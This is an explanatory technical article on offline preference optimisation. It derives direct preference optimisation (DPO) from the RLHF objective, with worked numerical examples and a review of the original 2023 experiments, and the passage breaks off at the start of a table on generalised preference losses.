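# Offline preference optimisation with log-ratio and token-level objectives

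## Learning from preference pairs: the background

Offline preference optimisation is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model on a fixed collection of comparisons. Each comparison contains two responses to the same prompt and records which one a judge preferred. The model trains only on these responses and generates no new ones during training. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that became widely known with ChatGPT. DPO keeps RLHF's objective and its statistical model of human preference, so RLHF has to be explained first.

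Preference training is one of several stages that follow a model's initial training on web text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; September 2026 edition) places it after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to answer questions. Lambert distinguishes it from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which improves performance in domains such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. He says preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that people recognise but cannot easily specify, and improves capability to a lesser extent.

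### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, $y_{<t}$, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in its place:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

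Log-probabilities add over tokens because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a response of probability 0.09, and their natural logarithms, −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, add up to −2.41, the logarithm of 0.09. Working with the sum also avoids numbers too small for a computer to represent. A response of 300 tokens at 0.5 each has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic, but its log-probability is about −208.

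Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, set out how the vocabulary of reinforcement learning maps onto this process. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's distribution over next tokens is the policy. Hence the habit of referring to the model in training as the policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Preference methods compare it with a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which training started. The comparison takes the form of a log-ratio, and this too splits into one term per token:

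$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The log-ratio is zero when the policy and the reference model give the response the same probability, and about 0.69 when the policy gives it twice the probability that the reference model does.

### What a preference dataset contains

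Each record contains a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In its basic form, it does not include how strongly the judge preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference pairs for InstructGPT, its instruction-following model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test. They ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and from the contractors themselves. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs. Most of the responses came from supervised models, and the rest came from policies already trained by reinforcement learning.

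Preference labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) report in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that Anthropic chose its crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and accepted agreement of only about 63% between them and its researchers. Another language model, working from a written rubric, can supply the preferences instead of a person. Datasets have also grown. Tülu 3, a fully published post-training recipe, uses about a million preference pairs, according to Lambert.

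Some developers ask people to score responses instead of comparing them. Xiao and Zhu point out that different people give inconsistent scores to similar responses, and that a model fitted to absolute scores fits the inconsistency along with the judgement. Comparisons remove some of this inconsistency, since a harsh marker and a lenient one may still agree on which of two answers is better. They are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which require someone to write a good answer from scratch.

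### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward model

A comparison gives only a winner and a loser. To turn many comparisons into a number for each response, RLHF relies on a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

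Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the first response's reward is 1 higher than the second's, judges should prefer the first about 73% of the time, since $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$.

| Reward gap (chosen minus rejected) | Probability of the recorded preference | Loss on that pair |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
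| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 |

Two properties of the model matter later. First, adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no preference probability, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. DPO depends on this. Second, the model constrains how preferences combine. If judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, both reward gaps are 1, and the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. No assignment of rewards can reproduce a population that on balance prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert treats the model as a useful approximation that often works well.

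It also gives a sense of how close the typical comparison is. If every pair had the same gap and labellers judged independently, the InstructGPT agreement rate of 72.6% would mean that each labeller picked the better response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.6. Real pairs surely vary, with some obvious and others close to a coin toss.

The hidden rewards are unknown, so developers train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to estimate them. The method is maximum likelihood: choose the parameters $\phi$ that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the average of the negative log-probability over the dataset $D$:

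$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\, \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big).$$

The last column of the table gives this loss for single pairs. The loss is steep where the reward model ranks the two responses in the wrong order and nearly flat where it ranks them correctly by a wide margin.

In practice the reward model is itself a language model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model with its token-predicting layer replaced by one that outputs a single number after the end of the response. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for their policy of 175 billion, because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable. They also found that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset led to overfitting within a single pass, since pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt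 together in a batch prevented this. When they split the labellers into groups, reward models predicted the preferences of labellers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of unfamiliar labellers 69.6% of the time, which is about as often as labellers agreed with each other.

### RLHF in three steps

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers written by people. Reward modelling follows, as described above. The third step is policy training, in which the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 31,000 prompts, without human labels, for policy training.

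Policy training maximises the following objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\, r_\phi(x, y)\;-\;\beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The KL divergence here is the average log-ratio over the policy's samples, so each sampled response contributes its reward minus $\beta$ times its log-ratio. For example, a response that is about 148 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model has a log-ratio of 5. If its reward is 2, it contributes 1.5 with $\beta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.5$ it contributes −0.5, and the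 objective would be higher if the policy kept the response's probability closer to its value under the reference model.

The objective needs both terms, because the penalty alone would leave the reference model unchanged and the reward alone would put all the policy's probability on the highest-scoring response. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons to avoid the second outcome. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves far enough from that data will produce poor responses that score well. A policy concentrated on one response also loses the reference model's variety. The combined objective has an exact closed-form solution, and DPO's derivation starts from it.

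### Why training on sampled text needs a method such as PPO

In supervised fine-tuning, the text is fixed, and the gradient shows how to change the parameters to raise its probability. The RLHF objective is an average over text sampled from the policy, so changing the parameters also changes which responses are sampled. Because the sampled tokens are discrete, the sampling step cannot be differentiated.

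A standard identity gets round this. Writing $R(x,y)$ for the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio, the gradient of the objective is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\; R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The procedure is then to sample responses, score them, and shift the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. The reward function can be anything that returns a number and, as Xiao and Zhu note, need not be differentiable. Scores vary widely between samples, which makes the gradient estimates noisy. Subtracting the score expected from the current state reduces this noise without biasing the estimates. The result is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a token is than the policy's average from that point. Estimating the expected score requires another network, the value model.

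Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm, adds a limit on the size of each update. It samples a batch of responses from a recent copy of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and reuses the batch for several updates. For each token it computes the ratio $\rho_t$ of the token's current probability to its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

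where $A_t$ is the advantage and clipping holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good token brings no further gain once it has become 20% more likely than it was at sampling. This ratio is easy to confuse with the log-ratio in the KL penalty, but the denominators differ: PPO refreshes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ at every round, while $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays frozen throughout.

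RLHF with PPO keeps four networks in memory (policy, reference, reward and value models) and generates new text throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and reference models.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction matters a good deal for what a penalty allows. The reverse KL averages the log-ratio over the policy's samples; the forward KL averages the opposite log-ratio over the reference model's samples. For a single prompt, leaving $x$ out of the notation, they are

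$$\text{reverse: } \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad \text{forward: } \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}.$$

Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses, and the policy assigns 99% to one and 1% to the other. The reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. If the policy's probability for the second response falls to zero, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, but the forward KL becomes infinite. Now suppose the reference model assigns nearly all its probability to one response and one part in a million to gibberish, while the policy assigns half its probability to the gibberish. The reverse KL is then 6.2, and the forward KL is only 0.69.

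RLHF uses the reverse KL, which heavily penalises the policy for producing text that is nearly impossible under the reference model. Wang and colleagues see this as protection against degenerate outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The reverse KL protects variety less evenly. If the policy collapses onto a single response, the penalty is the negative log-probability of that response under the reference model, which is small for a one-word answer and 208 for the 300-token response above. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, minimise a forward KL with the training data in place of the reference model. The forward KL can be estimated from samples drawn once from the reference model, while the reverse KL ordinarily requires new samples each time the policy changes.

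### Offline and online, on-policy and off-policy

Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while online training samples new responses from the current policy and has them scored during training. Data are on-policy if the policy being trained generated them (or, in PPO's case, a very recent copy of it did), and off-policy if another model or a person produced them.

Sources define "offline" differently. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls RLHF offline if only a pre-collected preference dataset is available, and online if developers can gather more preferences along the way. By that definition, PPO with a reward model fitted once to an existing dataset is offline RLHF, even though the policy trains on its own fresh samples. Wang and colleagues instead classify methods by the responses on which the policy trains, so they count PPO-based RLHF as on-policy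 and DPO as offline. Comparisons between PPO and DPO make sense only under this second definition.

In the standard DPO pipeline, developers sample pairs of responses from the reference model, collect preferences, then train on this fixed dataset without sampling again. The data are on-policy at the first update, because the policy and the reference model are still identical. They gradually become off-policy as training changes the policy. Many developers skip the sampling and reuse public datasets generated by other models, so their data are off-policy from the start. When the model that generated the data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference model, which narrows the mismatch. Coverage, meaning how well the fixed responses represent what the policy would come to generate, limits what any offline method can guarantee.

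## How DPO turns a log-ratio into a reward

RLHF first fits a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty. For any reward function, a short formula gives this optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning. Their contribution was to invert it, so that it gives the reward for which a given policy would be optimal. With the reward expressed this way, the loss that trains a reward model becomes a loss that trains the policy directly.

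### The best policy for a known reward

Both terms of the RLHF objective are averages over the policy's own responses. For a single prompt $x$ and a known reward $r$, they therefore combine into one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can also move inside the logarithm:

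$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{g(x,y)} \right], \qquad g(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, describes the denominator $g$ as the reference model reweighted by reward. If it were a probability distribution, the whole expression would be the KL divergence from the policy to that distribution. It is not one yet, because its values do not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing by their total, the partition function $Z(x)$, fixes this:

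$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The problem is now to minimise $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, the reward, the reference model and $\beta$, so the policy does not affect it. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

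The last step makes the strongest assumption in the derivation, that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. Rafailov and colleagues state it in their appendix as "a general non-parametric policy class". A real language model shares a fixed number of parameters across all prompts, so it may be unable to match $\pi^*$ on all of them. The derivation also needs $\beta > 0$, a finite $Z(x)$, and a reference model that gives every response some probability, since no reward can raise the probability of a response that the reference model gives zero.

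A prompt with only three possible responses shows how the formula works.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability, β = 0.1 | Optimal probability, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.0 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.12 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies C's reference probability by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and B's by about 2.7. B still ends up slightly ahead of C because it started with three times C's probability. With $\beta = 1$, the same rewards barely change the reference probabilities.

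The formula is exact but of little direct use for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1500}$ possible responses of 300 tokens alone. Nobody can compute this sum, so RLHF uses PPO instead.

### Reading the reward off the policy

Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

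The reward is the log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is 2.15, so the shared term is 0.077. C's log-ratio is $\log(0.343/0.1) = 1.23$, which contributes 0.123 and brings C's reward to 0.2. The inversion requires no new assumption, but the expression for the reward still contains the unknown $Z(x)$.

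It disappears in the next step, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

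$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, so it would not cancel in a comparison between responses to different prompts. Rafailov and colleagues make the same substitution in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, and show that $Z(x)$ also cancels when ranking more than two responses to the same prompt.

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is still unknown. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and chooses the parameters that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. With $h_\theta$ for the log-ratio difference, the loss is

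$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\, \log \sigma\big(\beta h_\theta\big), \qquad h_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

This is the reward model's loss with the reward model's output replaced by $\beta$ times the log-ratio. Later methods keep the margin $\beta h_\theta$ and apply a different function to it. The policy that minimises this loss is the same $\pi^*$ that RLHF would reach with the true reward if three conditions hold: preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy can represent any distribution, and the data contain enough comparisons among all the responses. In practice, each condition holds only approximately.

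*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, which requires the log-odds of preference to sum to zero around any cycle of three responses. Cyclic preferences always violate this condition, and transitive ones can too. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 73% of the time. The log-odds of A over B and of B over C are both about 1, and those of C over A are about −1, so the sum is about 1. No set of rewards fits these preferences, even though the judges rank the responses consistently.

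Wills and colleagues measure the failure by averaging the square of this sum over random triples of responses, and they prove that the average is zero exactly when some reward function fits the preferences. They also bound the extra loss that any such model must incur. A larger network can shrink the part of the bound that comes from the network's limits, but not the part that comes from the preferences. RLHF's usual reward model also assigns each response a single score, so this problem is not a reason to prefer RLHF to DPO.

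### Which rewards a log-ratio can express

The policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so the policy cannot raise every response's log-ratio at once. A reward function that gives +5 to every response therefore cannot be written as $\beta$ times a log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues show that this restriction excludes nothing that matters for preference training.

*Direct Preference Optimization* calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Preference data cannot distinguish between equivalent rewards under the Bradley–Terry model, because both responses in a comparison share the same prompt and $f(x)$ cancels. Equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy under the RLHF objective, because adding $f(x)$ multiplies every term $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and the normaliser $Z(x)$ by the same factor,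 $e^{f(x)/\beta}$.

The theorem is that every equivalence class contains a reward of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ if $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. The proof constructs this reward by subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward $r$ in the class. The result stays in the class because the subtracted amount depends only on the prompt. By the inversion formula, the result equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the optimal policy for $r$. In the three-response example, the rewards 0, 0.1 and 0.2 become −0.077, 0.023 and 0.123.

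Each equivalence class contains only one log-ratio reward. If two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ gave equivalent log-ratio rewards, then $\pi'(y \mid x)$ would equal $\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{f(x)/\beta}$ for every response $y$. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the factor must be 1 and the policies are identical. DPO thus fixes the arbitrary constant in the Bradley–Terry model in the one way that makes the optimal policy easy to derive from the reward.

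This is what Rafailov and colleagues mean by their subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. The implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, ranks responses to the same prompt. It can't be used to compare responses to different prompts, because the data leave the constant for each prompt undetermined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models share this limitation.

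Like the derivation before it, the theorem concerns arbitrary distributions. It does not show that a particular network can represent the policy that corresponds to the true reward.

Rafailov and colleagues also use the shared term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, to explain why PPO can be unstable. Subtracting it from the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can make PPO's gradient estimates much less noisy. PPO has to estimate the term, either with its value model, which can be hard to train, or from the reward of a human-written response, which is a single-sample estimate. DPO's implicit reward already has the term subtracted, so DPO doesn't need to estimate it.

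### The gradient and its weight

The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model's log-probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out when the loss is differentiated, except inside the weight:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[ \sigma(-\beta h_\theta)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big].$$

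The bracketed difference is the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)$ is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected response is preferred. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly therefore receive the most weight, and pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin receive little. The reference model affects only how far a pair moves the parameters, not the direction. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, every pair has a weight of one half.

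The weight is essential. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. Given Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote long strings of the word "when". They attribute this to unconstrained minimisation, since a log-probability has no lower limit and training keeps pushing the rejected response's down. DPO's weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4, although it never reaches zero.

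A larger $\beta$ multiplies the gradient, yet it keeps the policy closer to the reference model because the weight on each pair shrinks after a smaller change in the policy. For example, the weight falls to 0.1 when the margin reaches about 2.2, which takes a log-ratio difference of 4.4 with $\beta = 0.5$ but 22 with $\beta = 0.1$.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the KL constraint enters the DPO loss only implicitly, through the reference model. A DPO trainer does not need to measure the KL divergence of the policy's samples. RLHF applies its KL penalty to fresh samples in every batch, and Lambert notes that some RLHF runs adjust the penalty's strength during training. In DPO, developers choose $\beta$ before training, and $\beta$ and the dataset together determine the solution that training moves towards.

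### A worked example

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training has changed the log-probabilities of one pair as follows.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −50 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −42 | −60 |
| Log-ratio | −2 | −10 |
| Implicit reward | −0.2 | −1.0 |

The log-ratio difference is $h = -2 - (-10) = 8$, and the margin is 0.8. The DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(0.8)$, about 0.371, which is a considerable improvement on 0.693 at the start, when $h$ was zero. The weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.31.

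Yet the chosen response's log-probability fell by 2, so the policy is now about seven times less likely to produce it than the reference model is. The rejected response became about 22,000 times less likely. The loss depends only on the difference between these two changes in log-probability, so raising the chosen log-probability by 4 and lowering the rejected one by 4 would give the same loss. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for an open-source implementation, DPO typically works by suppressing rejected responses rather than promoting chosen ones.

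The loss also does not depend on which response is more probable in absolute terms. If the reference log-probabilities are reversed, so that the chosen response starts at −50 and the rejected one at −40, and they fall by 2 and 10 as before, the loss and the weight are unchanged. But the policy now gives the rejected response about seven times the probability of the chosen one (−50 against −52). Wills and colleagues make the general point that the loss orders responses by how much the policy has changed their probability relative to the reference model.

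Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, base an objection to the whole derivation on such cases. They argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the optimal RLHF policy gives each chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. From the closed-form solution,

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta},$$

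so a reference model that strongly favours the rejected response can outweigh the reward.

The formula is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The substitution into Bradley–Terry uses only the difference in rewards and never requires $\pi^*$ to favour the chosen response. In the reversed example, if judges prefer the chosen response 69% of the time, its reward is 0.8 higher, and the RLHF optimum has a log-ratio difference of 8. That optimum also leaves the rejected response seven times as probable as the chosen one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can produce such a policy and call it the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. Their result is better read as a warning that, with either RLHF or DPO, a poor reference model and a large $\beta$ can leave the policy favouring responses that people like less.

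They add that DPO's weight becomes too small for the policy to escape this region. The size of this effect depends on the log-ratio difference needed to make the two responses equally probable. In the reversed example that difference is 10, where the weight is still 0.27. If it were 50, the weight would be below 0.01.

### What a training run computes

A DPO trainer needs four numbers for each pair: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and under the reference model. It computes each one by running the model on the prompt followed by the response, then summing the log-probabilities the model assigns to the response tokens, excluding the prompt tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives pseudocode for this procedure, which tracks gradients for the policy's two passes but not for the reference model's.

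The network scores all the tokens of an existing response in one pass, whereas generating a response takes one step per token. This is much of why DPO needs less compute than PPO. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds that RLHF is sensitive to its training settings.

The reference model never changes, so its two log-probabilities for each pair are constants. A developer can compute them once, store them, and remove the reference model from memory. The two million numbers for a million pairs take up about 8 megabytes at 32-bit precision, while a 70-billion-parameter reference model takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes using this method to train a 70-billion-parameter model. Its developers also ran the chosen and rejected responses through the network separately instead of in one double-sized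 batch, which further reduced peak memory. In tests on Llama 3.1, the two changes left the training loss nearly identical.

The policy's log-probabilities change with every update, so the trainer has to recompute them each time. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out that the chosen and rejected sequences begin with the same prompt, which the network processes twice unless the implementation shares the work. Caching the reference model's log-probabilities requires keeping the same reference model for the whole run, so Hugging Face's trainer does not allow caching together with its option to update the reference model during training. If the user supplies no reference model, the trainer uses the policy as it was before the first update.

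The same trainer logs the average implicit reward of chosen and of rejected responses, the average margin, and the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. It also logs the plain log-probabilities, which are worth watching because they would reveal the fall in the worked example, whereas the margin alone would look like progress. Wills and colleagues call the share of correctly ordered pairs contextual preference accuracy. They show that its distance from the best achievable value is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss, which is the loss above the lowest value that any predictor could reach. An excess loss of 0.02 therefore guarantees an accuracy within 20 percentage points of the best. This bound is loose, and they caution that high accuracy does not by itself establish that the policy writes better responses.

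### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. By default they used $\beta = 0.1$, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. For summarisation they raised $\beta$ to 0.5.

The most controlled test used film reviews from IMDb. GPT-2-large received the first two to eight tokens of a review and had to continue it with positive sentiment. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and Rafailov and colleagues used the classifier's scores to form six preference pairs per opening. Because they knew the true reward, they could measure how much of it each method obtained at a given KL divergence from the reference model. They made 22 training runs with different methods and settings and evaluated each policy every 100 steps.

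DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores. Errors in a learned reward model therefore cannot explain why that version did worse than DPO. The remaining explanation is how well PPO optimised the objective at the settings tested. The result supports the derivation, but in a setting that suits it unusually well, because the texts are short and the preferences come from a single numerical score.

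The second task was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%. DPO's win rate also fell less at higher temperatures, where PPO's could drop to that of the original GPT-J. On news articles from CNN/DailyMail, which neither policy was trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

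Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human judges, mostly Stanford students, who preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary, but only 47% when they did not, so the wording changed which method won. The main results use the concise version because it agreed better with people, though the human judges agreed with one another only 65% of the time on these pairs. DPO's advantage over PPO looks real but small, and the 58% win rate has a margin of error of about six points, probably more because most pairs received two judgements.

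The comparison with PPO was much weaker for dialogue. The task used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations and the Pythia-2.8B model. Rafailov and colleagues used a publicly available PPO model instead of training their own, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the untuned Pythia-2.8B. As a rough substitute for PPO, they sampled 128 responses per prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or exceeded this baseline and was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the dataset's chosen responses, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The experiment shows that DPO worked on real conversations, but not that it beats a well-tuned PPO model.

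The published samples also show that GPT-4 can misjudge simple arithmetic. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered 9 and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 judged the dataset's chosen response, 11, to be the accurate one.

Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO would behave in much larger models, and whether a slight decline late in one of their dialogue runs was over-optimisation. Lambert recalls that before other developers could adopt the method, they had to find suitable data and hyperparameters, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. By his account, this took until about the autumn of 2023, when models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 brought DPO into wide use.

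## Changing the loss applied to the margin

DPO applies a logistic loss to the margin $\beta h_\theta$ because the Bradley–Terry model is logistic. Other choices are possible. A developer can train a reward model with some other function of the reward difference, then put $\beta h_\theta$ in place of that difference, as in DPO's derivation. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write the whole family as

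$$\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\; f\big(\beta h_\theta\big).$$

They show that the policy with the lowest loss solves the KL-regularised RLHF objective for whichever reward function minimises the same $f$. Changing $f$ therefore changes the reward inferred from the comparisons.

The candidates for $f$ come from binary classification. Ideally, training would minimise the number of pairs in the wrong order, but the gradient of that count is zero almost everywhere, so statisticians replace the count with a smoother function. Tang and colleagues build the family from convex functions and require $f$ to slope downwards at zero, so that the first updates move the margin in the right direction. The last of their six examples, the Savage loss, is not convex, however. The table gives the slopes of all six at four values of the margin, $u = \beta h_\theta$.

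| Loss | $f(u)$ | Slope at −2 | At 0 | At 2 | At 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
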